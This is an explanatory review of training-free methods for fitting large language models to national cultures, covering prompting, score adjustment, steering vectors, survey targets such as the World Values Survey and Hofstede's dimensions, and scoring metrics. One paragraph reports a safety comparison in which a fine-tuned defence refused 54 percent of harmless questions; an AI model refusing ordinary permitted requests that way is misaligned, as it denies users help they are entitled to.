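# Training-free cultural alignment of large language models: methods, benchmarks and trade-offs

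## What it means to fit an unchanged model to a culture

A large language model's cultural alignment is the degree to which its answers match those researchers have recorded from people of a given culture, usually defined by country. Training-free methods try to improve that match without changing the model's weights. They reword the request, adjust the scores the model uses to choose an answer, or alter its internal computation as it runs. Interest in these methods grew because people all over the world ask models for everyday advice, but the models tend to answer from a single, broadly Western cultural default.

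An employee might ask a chatbot whether to contradict a manager in a meeting. In Denmark the answer is probably yes. According to *Danish Business Culture*, a guide for newcomers from How to Live in Denmark, employees may disagree with the boss if they are respectful and have their facts ready, and the boss will probably be angrier with a yes-man who let an obvious flaw pass. The City of Odense's *Danish work culture* page also describes a flat hierarchy. In Japan, disagreeing with someone of rank is taboo, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, which suggests that bosses who want open disagreement consider skipping the meeting. Good advice for an employee in Copenhagen is therefore to speak up and bring figures, while an employee in Osaka would probably do better to raise the point privately beforehand.

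Those are guidebook generalisations, and the measured differences are messier. One item in the Values Survey Module 2013, Geert Hofstede's questionnaire for comparing national cultures, asks nearly the same question, how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. It is one of four items intended to measure "power distance", the degree to which people expect and accept unequal power. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) analysed answers to it from a survey of 57 countries. Across the 51 countries with a published power-distance score from Hofstede's framework, the answers had a correlation of only 0.14 with that score. A model that fits one record of a culture may therefore not fit another, so a claim of cultural alignment means little unless the record is specified.

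### Values, norms and local knowledge

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) defines culture alignment as the process of fitting a system to the shared beliefs, values and norms of its users from a specific culture. Most experiments measure something narrower, which is how closely a model's answers match recorded answers from a country. A close match does not show whether anyone in that country wants a machine to answer that way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) cautions that its own tests show how models respond to a country's language or name and do not measure what that country's people want or believe.

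Studies also differ in what they try to match, often under the same label. Values are what people think right or important, such as whether authority deserves more respect. Norms are the unwritten rules about what is acceptable in a situation. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies on how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations, including arguing at the workplace. Local knowledge covers what people eat, celebrate or are called. For the employee, it would include forms of address. In Vietnam, according to Cultural Atlas' *Vietnamese Culture*, colleagues will want to know a newcomer's age so they can address them properly.

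A model can get one of these right and another wrong. It could supply the correct Vietnamese form of address but recommend a blunt public objection. The same values can also support different norms. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test built on health questions, pairs norms with the values behind them. One of its Vietnamese entries is that a person may say "yes" to show that they are listening, without understanding the advice or intending to follow it. The test links this norm to harmony, politeness and saving face. It also links harmony and politeness to two other norms, deferring to the adviser as an authority and talking indirectly about sensitive matters. Knowing that a society prizes harmony is therefore not enough to predict which of these norms it has.

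There is decent evidence that current models are weak on norms in particular. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared the average survey ratings of all 150 combinations in all 90 societies with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the survey averages did. Their average correlation with the survey on which societies were stricter or more permissive was between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Value surveys focus heavily on contested topics such as homosexuality and abortion, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model is reliable about office manners.

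### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number for every token that could come next. This number is the answer score, or logit, and higher scores mean likelier tokens. If the employee's question is a choice between A (object in the meeting) and B (raise it privately afterwards), the probability of A relative to B is

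P(A) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

The probability of each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With scores of 3 for A and 2 for B, the model chooses A, speaking up, with a probability of about 73 percent. Raising B's score by 2 lowers that probability to about 27 percent. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses this formula to measure a model's leanings directly from its scores, because models often answer plain survey questions neutrally or refuse to answer them.

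The model turns the input into scores through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the small models that Dang and colleagues tested. Each layer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and passes it on. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Hidden states change with every request, but training fixes the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer updates the vectors. Researchers call a model frozen when nobody alters its weights. A frozen model can still give quite different answers, because anything added to the input changes the hidden states and therefore the scores. The usual place to add something is the system prompt, an instruction that the developer puts before the user's message.

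### Three levels of access

A method is training-free if it changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) group such methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the step at which the model turns scores into tokens one at a time. When choosing a method, the access it requires matters at least as much. Methods that act before or after decoding can work with text alone, while those that act during it need the answer scores or the hidden states.

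The simplest text-only method before decoding is a system prompt such as "You are a person living in Vietnam", followed by the question about the manager. The prompt can also include evidence. *Self-Alignment* (2024) adds example questions and answers built from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated cross-national survey of values. After decoding, a second request could have the model compare its draft advice with a description of Vietnamese office manners and rewrite whatever clashes, but this would make every answer take longer. Pan and colleagues list cultural variance among the problems that prompt-based work has left underexplored, and most of the methods they review target safety.

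Access to the model's answer scores allows finer adjustments. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, which asks the model the same two-option question under four descriptions of people from a country (three age groups and one national aggregate). It records the gap between the scores of A and B each time and moves the model's own gap towards the average. For the employee, the four Vietnamese personas might all favour the private word, some strongly and some barely, and the final probability would reflect that. The method suits questions with listed options, but is harder to apply when the employee wants a page of advice.

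The deepest level is the hidden state itself. Here the developer adds a steering vector *v*, a direction obtained by contrasting opposite answers, at a few chosen layers while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *α* × *v*.

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. For the meeting question, *v* might run from deference to authority towards independence, so a developer would use a positive *α* for Denmark and a negative one for Vietnam, without naming either country in the prompt. The developer must run the model on their own machines and be able to change its intermediate values during computation.

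Pan and colleagues class every method that acts during decoding as unusable with closed models. That is right for methods that use hidden states, but it seems too strict for those that use only answer scores. DISCA only reads the scores of the options, so it could work with a closed model if the vendor returned them.

### Where "training-free" becomes doubtful

A method can leave a model's weights frozen and still be fitted to a culture in other ways. Dang and colleagues build their steering vectors from texts that mention no country, but they choose the strength *α* by minimising the distance between the steered model and the target country's position in the WVS. They then report the distance to that same position on fresh scenarios. This is good evidence that steering can reach a known position, and much weaker evidence that it would match the values of a country nobody had surveyed.

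DISCA keeps its input data more separate from the data used to score it. Its personas come from WVS data, while its main test uses judgments from a separate experiment on crash dilemmas, and the method never receives those judgments. It still depends on existing survey data.

The label "training-free" is also questionable for methods that use helper models. Pan and colleagues include Aligner, a separately trained model that rewrites another model's answers, and several methods in which a reward model (a model trained to grade text) guides the choice of tokens. The answering model stays frozen in all of these, but someone had to train the helper, and training one for each culture would bring back most of the work that the label suggests is avoided. Pan and colleagues also concede that a base model may need fine-tuning before training-free methods work on it. The label is best read as a description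 of the last step. It also helps to know what a method's designers fitted and whether they fitted it to answers from the same country they tested it on.

### Why leave the model alone

The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing training on examples from the target culture. It is often unavailable because the companies behind many of the strongest models do not release the weights. Even when it is available, it needs data and a training run for each culture. Adapters, small add-on modules that developers train in place of the whole model, reduce the computation needed, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't help when data is missing or the model is closed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that many firms build products on someone else's model and will adopt a cultural fix only if it is simple and does not strain their budget.

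Dao-Sy and colleagues add an argument about fairness that seems to me the strongest of the lot.

The countries whose preferences differ most from a model's default generally have the least preference data, computing power and vendor access to correct it. Any remedy that needs a dataset for each country will reach them last. DISCA only partly solves this problem, since the WVS covers about 66 countries and territories.

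However, fine-tuning can use far more examples than fit in a prompt, and it adds no computation to each later answer. Pan and colleagues ran a small comparison of safety methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. A prompt with three worked examples withstood 66.6 percent of adversarial attacks. A fine-tuned defence withstood 94.6 percent but also refused 54 percent of harmless questions. A method that steers hidden states withstood 97.8 percent and refused fewer than 1 percent of harmless questions. These results come from one older model and a safety task, so they provide little direct evidence about culture. But the three-example prompt was weak on cases unlike its examples, and that is a fair worry for manners too, because no prompt can list every situation.

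The choice of method depends on whether a model already contains the cultural knowledge it fails to express. If it does, a better prompt or a change to its hidden states may elicit that knowledge. If it does not, someone has to supply the facts, in the prompt or through training. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling could not tell whether missing or unexpressed knowledge explains why their models' estimates differed so little between societies. Prompting in local languages removed between 22 and 69 percent of the shortfall in variation, which suggests that the models had knowledge they were not expressing. But when the researchers tested four societies in each of four languages, the added variation followed the survey more closely in only two of the four models.

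### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Nearly all of this research uses a proxy for culture that is easier to record. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. The proxy was region in 37 papers, language in 35, and both in 17.

Language is the more convenient proxy because every request is written in one. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the language of an ordinary request for advice changes the cultural context of the answer. But language is a crude proxy. As *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out, a health question in Spanish might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Self-Alignment* simply assigns each language to a single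 country. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the everyday-norms survey in the same Arabic version, and none of the four models that Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling examined recovered the measured difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

*CuBEs* (2026), a set of behavioural tests, uses country as a proxy for culture but acknowledges that culture also varies with class, gender, religion and ethnicity, and that a single regional baseline can hide these differences. Adilazuarda and colleagues add caste, which they think researchers neglect because Western debates about diversity shape the list of categories. They also borrow anthropology's distinction between thin descriptions, which record from outside what people in a group do or believe, and thick descriptions, which include those people's own explanations. Survey averages are thin descriptions.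 They might show that Vietnamese employees seldom contradict a manager, but not whether the reason, which an adviser would most want to know, is respect, fear for the job or the expectation of a better moment later.

A country's average values may also differ from those of the person asking. The conditions of use on Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* page allow the questionnaire to be used only for comparing matched samples from two or more societies, not for comparing organisations, occupations or individuals. The employee with the difficult manager is one individual in one organisation. DISCA's separate personas for young, middle-aged and older people capture a little of the variation within a country, but not differences by class, religion or ethnicity.

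## The surveys and cultural dimensions used as targets

To compare a model with a country, researchers first have to summarize thousands of individual survey answers. They can keep each question separate and record the share of the country's respondents who chose each option, which makes the target a distribution. Or they can average the answers and combine several questions into a score on a broader dimension, such as power distance, which makes the target a single point. Single points are easier to plot and compare, but a country divided between two extremes can get the same score as a country of moderates.

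### The World Values Survey and its map

Most cultural alignment targets come from the World Values Survey (WVS). National teams give adults in their country a shared questionnaire, mostly in face-to-face interviews. The seventh wave asked everyone 290 questions on topics from religion to trust in the police. The European Values Study (EVS) has asked many of the same questions since the early 1980s. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German archive that maintains the EVS data, merges the latest completed wave of each survey and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Adding the earlier waves gives 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories, according to the EVS's *new dataset versions*.

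The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced this material to a chart with two axes, built from ten questions:

- **Traditional to secular-rational:** how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud they are of their nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and which qualities children should learn at home (the options include independence, obedience and religious faith).
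- **Survival to self-expression:** how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether they have signed or might sign a petition, and which two of four national goals matter most (order, more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, free speech).

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first axis as how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the second as how free people are from kinship obligations when planning their lives. The second description is poorly supported, since none of the five questions mentions family.

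Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, explain how to rebuild the map. They standardised the answers and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of questions on which people differ most. They kept the first two components, PC1 and PC2, and rotated them so that each question counts mainly towards one axis. Each respondent's position is then

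x (survival to self-expression) = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y (traditional to secular-rational) = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

A country's position is the average of its yearly scores, and each yearly score is the average over that year's respondents. Tao and colleagues placed a model on the map by asking it the same ten questions and applying the same weights to its answers.

The two axes account for only 39 percent of the variation in individuals' answers. A description of the map hosted by KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, puts the figure at more than 70 percent for variation between countries. Both figures can be right, because averaging removes the differences among people in the same country. The map is therefore a good summary of how countries differ on these ten questions, but a rather poor guide to individuals' answers.

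### Hofstede's six dimensions

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, first based his framework of cultural dimensions on surveys that IBM gave its employees between 1967 and 1972. The framework now has six dimensions, with published country scores that run roughly from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Power distance | People expect and accept unequal power |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate family only |
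| Masculinity | People prefer achievement, assertiveness and material reward |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable |
| Long-term orientation | People value thrift and education as preparation for the future |
| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life and have fun freely |

The Values Survey Module 2013 measures each dimension with four questions, 24 in all. With the weights that Gerlach and Eriksson list, the power-distance score is

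35 × (q7 − q2) + 25 × (q20 − q23) + C.

Each q is a sample's average answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Question 7 asks how important it is to be consulted by one's boss, and question 2 how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Question 20 is about subordinates being afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. If the average answer to question 20 rises by one point, the score rises by 25.

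The constant C shifts the scores into a convenient range, so a score can be interpreted only by comparison with another sample's score. Geert Hofstede requires the samples to be matched. This condition is hard to apply to language models because nobody can say which group of people a model would match in age, job and education.

Two other frameworks are used less often. Shalom Schwartz surveyed the basic values of schoolteachers and university students in 38 nations. The GLOBE project surveyed middle managers in 62 societies about leadership. Some benchmarks use other material instead of value surveys. NormAd uses stories about etiquette, MultiTP uses crash dilemmas, BLEnD uses questions about everyday local facts, and NormBank collects norms for particular situations.

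### GlobalOpinionQA

Researchers can also compare models with survey answers directly, without using cultural dimensions. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA from 353 WVS questions and 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, they compare the probability that a model gives each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it.

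Individual survey questions can show differences that a two-axis map would hide. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of American respondents and 83.08 percent of Russian respondents chose it. The model was more one-sided than the Americans, who are supposed to be its closest match.

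### Scoring the match

On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the usual score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the model's point and the country's:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²).

For scale, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's when they asked it to answer as an average human being.

For distributions, Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let P be the country's shares, Q the model's probabilities and M the average of the two. Then

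JS = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)),

where the sums run over the answer options. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Durmus and colleagues report 1 − JS, averaged over questions, as a similarity score.

This formula ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 does no better than one that always answers 10. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *WorldValuesBench*, object to such measures for this reason and use the Wasserstein distance. They rescale all answers to run from 0 to 1 and compute

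W = ∫₀¹ |U(t) − V(t)| dt,

where U(t) and V(t) are the shares of human and model answers at or below t. W is the least amount of shifting along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other, so near misses cost little.

Soft accuracy compares single answers. In its usual form, for a model's answer m, a person's answer h and a scale with K points,

soft accuracy = 1 − |m − h| / (K − 1),

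averaged over people and questions.

These scores can disagree widely. In a hypothetical country, people rate the statement "An employee should contradict a manager who is wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The shares of people choosing 1 through 5 are 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30 percent, so the average answer is 3. Model A always answers 3. Model B always answers 5. Model C answers 1 through 5 in 25, 15, 10, 15 and 35 percent of its responses.

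| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (country: 3.0) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Soft accuracy against individuals (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Model A matches the average exactly, although 90 percent of the population chose a different answer. Model C represents the country's answers by far the most accurately, and it scores best on both distribution measures. Jensen-Shannon distance also ranks B above A, because 30 percent of people answered 5. Soft accuracy ranks A first, because a neutral answer is never far from anyone's, while C will sometimes answer 5 for a person who answered 1. Tuning a method to raise soft accuracy could therefore favor neutral answers that hide disagreement within the population.

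Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, and its answers were less spread out than those of the Russians surveyed. The model assigned 73.9 percent probability to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable". Among the Russians surveyed, about 31 percent chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 percent chose "morally acceptable".

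Each of these scores also needs a baseline. Zhao and colleagues found that two small models, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, did worse than spreading the answers evenly over the scale. A baseline is even more important for correlations. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, describe each country by the share of its people in favour of each topic, and most pairs of countries they studied correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model could therefore correlate at 0.8 with Denmark merely by reproducing the views that most countries share.

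### Answers that cluster near the middle

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's 24 questions to five American and five Chinese models. They told each model to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries, and repeated this in 20 languages. Averaged over the models, the answers for all 20 countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, while the published human scores were much further apart.

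When a model says nearly the same thing for every country, plain distance favours whichever countries happen to be average. India came out as the best match on that measure, and Sukiennik and colleagues call this incidental, because India's published scores lie close to the global average. Their correction is the deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country),

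with both distances averaged over the six dimensions. This follows the equation in the paper. Its prose instead describes the top half as the model's own distance from the global average, which is a different quantity.

Under the equation's version of the score, a model that ignored the country and always gave the global average would score exactly 1, a benchmark the paper does not mention. Only five of the 20 countries score above 1: the United States (1.99), Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India and Spain (both 1.02). Vietnam scores 0.73 and Bangladesh is last at 0.59. For most countries, repeating the global average would have been more accurate than the models' role-played answers.

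The ratio also has a drawback, because it can give a less accurate answer a higher score. An error of 20 points on a country 25 points from the average scores 1.25, while an error of 5 points on a country 4 points from the average scores 0.8. The ratio is useful for judging whether a model adapts to the country at all, but the plain distance matters more for someone in India who wants a suitable answer.

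Some of the clustering may also be an artefact of rescaling. Raw power-distance scores can span 480 points, and Sukiennik and colleagues rescaled the models' scores to run from 0 to 100 without giving the rescaling formula. If they mapped the whole possible range onto the 100-point scale, a one-point change on the question about fear would move the score by only about 5 points, and scores from real people would cluster near the middle too. Running human answers through the same procedure would show whether this happened.

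Still, studies using other instruments also found shrinkage. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed Gemma-4-31B, a recent open model from Google, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. When asked to answer for particular countries, it consistently stopped short of the country's real position, and its simulated respondents were far more alike than real ones. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling also found that models show less than half the real variation in everyday norms. When asked for a typical human, though, Gemma landed among the Catholic countries of Europe rather than at the global centre. The shrinkage looks real, but the point that answers shrink towards seems to depend on the instrument.

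### Is Hofstede's questionnaire a sound target?

Gerlach and Eriksson's study of 57 countries makes it hard to accept Sukiennik and colleagues' description of the Values Survey Module as a gold standard. The full scales did little better than the single question on fear of the boss discussed earlier. Their correlations with Hofstede's published scores were 0.17 for power distance, 0.23 for individualism and 0.28 for indulgence. Answers to the four questions in each scale were also poorly correlated with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, should by convention exceed 0.70, but it was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance.

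This undermines any test that gives models the 2013 questionnaire and compares their results with the published scores, which come largely from older questions. People who answer the questionnaire do not reproduce those scores either, so a model that copied human answers perfectly would look badly misaligned, at least on these three dimensions.

Paul Spector and colleagues had already found poor consistency in the 1994 version across 23 countries. Hofstede replied that the country scores were well established as valid, so the scales had to be reliable, and that badly matched samples might explain the result. Spector and Cary Cooper then controlled for sample composition and saw no improvement. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated their own analysis on young female students only, and the scales remained inconsistent. Their samples reproduced differences between countries in the WVS autonomy index,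 with a correlation of 0.65, so the samples probably don't explain the inconsistency.

The better defence of Hofstede is a meta-analysis by Vas Taras and colleagues, in which replications matched his original country scores fairly closely. However, many of those replications used other questionnaires, and the match weakened over time. Gerlach and Eriksson add that studies that failed to reproduce Hofstede's scores may have been less likely to be published. But 79 percent of the respondents in their own study were students, many of whom probably had little experience of bosses. On balance, the original dimensions may well describe something real, but the current questionnaire measures it badly. Translation is also a problem for tests in several languages, because Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page posts volunteers' translations without quality control.

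### Two axes that move together

The Inglehart–Welzel map rests on firmer data, but country averages on its two axes are correlated. Tao and colleagues treat the axes as orthogonal, but the rotation makes the scores uncorrelated only across individuals. The World Values Survey reports that as populations become richer and better educated, they move from the lower left of the map to the upper right, scoring higher on both axes.

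If country positions are correlated in this way, straight-line distance counts one underlying difference twice. A model that is 2 units too high on both axes gets about the same distance as one that is 2.8 units off on a single axis. But the first model's answers resemble those of a richer, more secular country, which is a common error, while the second's combine values in a way that may not occur in any country. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation, would differ between the two models.

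In support of the map, the World Values Survey reports that successive waves since the early 1980s have reproduced both axes, with very stable relative positions for countries. Abels and colleagues also cite independent studies that recovered a similar structure. Measuring models on both axes shows a pattern that a single axis would miss. All five GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested leaned towards self-expression, but they were scattered on the other axis, with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on the secular side and GPT-4-turbo closer to the traditional end.

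### Whose average, and from when?

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages hide a good deal of disagreement within countries, but argue that a comparison needs some simplifying assumption. That is fair for ranking countries. Comparing whole distributions of answers partly addresses the problem, but it does not help if the sample leaves people out. According to GESIS's published fieldwork records, interviewers in the latest Indian survey worked only in Hindi, those in Pakistan only in Urdu and those in Kenya only in Swahili. The Indian target therefore represents only Indians who could complete a long interview in Hindi. A good national score can also hide a poor score for a subgroup. Using a strict threshold, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo matched urban respondents better than rural ones.

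The answers are also ageing. The American interviews in the joint dataset date from April and May 2017, both Ukrainian surveys from 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion, and the Indian interviews from 2023. Hofstede's website compares cultural scores to climate data, which change slowly, unlike share prices. The World Values Survey also stresses stability, but it describes a steady drift across its map, so old positions slowly go out of date. A model that reflected a real change in opinion since 2017 would score lower as a result.

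New survey waves will replace the current ones. The World Values Survey (2025) began its eighth wave in January 2024 and aims to cover more than 80 countries. About 60 percent of the questionnaire will carry over, so many items will be directly comparable (IPSA, *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*). The European fieldwork started in December 2025 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*). The official dates for the eighth wave are 2024 to 2026, but Alexander (2022), in the final report on the South African survey, *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, expects it to finish only by the end of 2028.

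New survey answers would also make for a cleaner test, because a model cannot have been trained on results that did not exist when its training ended. Abels and colleagues warn that models may find the Inglehart–Welzel framework unusually easy because so much has been written about it.

Coverage is the hardest problem to fix. Only four of the 92 countries and territories in the joint dataset are in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Older waves fill some gaps with older answers, but Tao and colleagues still had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten map questions had no valid answers there. Good coverage takes a lot of fieldwork. In South Africa, interviewers for the new wave surveyed 4,000 people, roughly three times the usual sample, in seven languages. The World Values Survey is looking for researchers to run surveys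 in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East, but they have to raise the fieldwork money themselves.

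## Naming the country in the prompt

Cultural prompting adds one sentence to the prompt, telling the model which country to answer for. The developer needs survey data only to check the result. Tao and colleagues established the method with a test published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten Inglehart–Welzel questions, first without naming a country and then for each of 107 countries and territories.

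The version without a country described the model as "an average human being" responding to a survey question. The other version began with a country, for example "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and was otherwise the same. Tao and colleagues wrote ten variants of the prompt because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. The variants replaced "average human being" with terms such as "typical person", "individual" and "world citizen", and the researchers averaged the ten resulting map positions. They used only one variant for GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew the model too early for them to test the rest. All the prompts were in English.

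### The default position

When the prompt asked for the answers of an "average human being" and named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries, a fairly small and unusual part of humanity. The nearest country was Finland for GPT-4o, the Netherlands for GPT-4-turbo, Sweden for GPT-3.5-turbo and Australia for GPT-4. Jordan was the furthest from all four, at distances between 4.10 and 5.14.

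*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models from Meta, Google and OpenAI and found the same lean, with all five close together on the self-expression side of the map. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) prompted the same five models with 234 occupations instead of countries. Jobs in accounting and auditing moved the answers towards the secular end, and jobs in religion moved them towards the traditional end, but most answers stayed in the Western-leaning region.

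Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the bias: the English prompts, the mix of training text, and the values of developers based in the United States. Later work weakens the case for the prompts and the developers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, and the models were still biased towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were closer to the United States than to China under every prompt tested, including Chinese prompts that named China. The study used Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire, whose weaknesses make the exact distances doubtful. Still, the training text now looks like the most likely of the three causes.

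### What one sentence changed

Naming the country brought the average distance down for every model that Tao and colleagues tested.

| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Countries and territories that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
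| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that improved is a poor measure on its own, because GPT-3 improved on more countries than GPT-4o did but its average gain was only a third as large. GPT-4o's most striking improvement was for Jordan, where the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Even with the country named, GPT-4o's average distance was still large at 1.57, about the same as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

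The result also holds outside OpenAI's commercial models. Eren and colleagues used a shorter addition, "You are a citizen of" followed by the country, and the mean distance from the survey positions fell for all five of their models. Llama 3.3 ended up closest, with its distance falling from 2.22 to 0.97. Gemma 3's distance fell from 3.09 to 2.01, but it was still far from most of the countries it was supposed to represent.

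### Why Finland got worse

For 29 percent of countries and territories, naming the country failed to bring GPT-4o closer. The five largest deteriorations were these:

| Country or territory | Distance, no country | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Four of the five countries were already good matches before the prompt named them, which partly explains why naming them made the match worse. GPT-4o's default answers, given as an average human being, happened to be close to Finland's. Once the prompt named Finland, the model had to answer as a Finn, and its answers for named countries were off by 1.57 on average. If they were off by exactly 1.57 for every country, the match would get worse for every country that started closer than that.

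That explanation is incomplete, because the miss for Finland was well above average. The default answers were 0.20 from Finland, and the answers given when the prompt named Finland were 2.43 from it. Naming the country must therefore have moved the model's position by at least 2.23, more than half the distance from its default to Jordan.

Two explanations are plausible, and they predict movement in opposite directions. The model may have exaggerated, treating the mention of a country as a sign that its people must differ from everyone else. Or its answers may have moved towards the middle of the map, as the role-played answers in Sukiennik and colleagues' study did on Hofstede's dimensions. This would do the most harm to countries near the edge of the map, such as Finland. It is impossible to tell from the distances alone which happened. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton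 thesis covering eight models and eight countries, makes the related point that getting closer to a country and moving in the right direction do not always go together.

The questionnaire probably magnified any change in the models' answers. Tao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so a model's answers cannot show that Finns are divided. The question about trusting other people has only two answers. If 30 percent of all respondents say that most people can be trusted, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46, and switching answers moves the model by about 2.2 standard deviations on that question. Two or three such switches could move it across a good part of the map.

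Taiwan needs a different explanation because it was a poor match to begin with. The model seems to have been wrong about what Taiwan is like.

A developer who names the country only where the default fits badly needs survey data to identify those countries. Even then, a default that fits Finland on ten questions may not fit it on an eleventh.

### Longer and better-tuned prompts

Researchers soon tried to improve on the single-sentence prompt. In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had four models simulate survey respondents from Egypt and the United States, using personas in Arabic and English that included details such as social class and region. Their work helped establish that how closely a model's answers match those of real respondents depends on the prompt's language and the kind of person it describes. They also proposed "anthropological prompting", an early attempt to improve the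 match by asking the model to reason about the persona's circumstances as an anthropologist would before it answers.

Eren and colleagues automated the writing of the prompt with DSPy, a framework that optimises prompt wording. One model proposes instructions, and the software keeps the one that brings the target model closest to the survey positions of a set of training countries. They tuned the wording on 80 percent of the countries and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that each country was used for testing.

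The best version of this procedure beat the hand-written sentence on four of the five models. Llama 4 improved the most, from 2.01 to 0.82, while Llama 3.3 got worse, from 0.97 to 1.35. The results also depend on which model proposes the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the tuned prompts for Gemma 3 did worse than "You are a citizen of".

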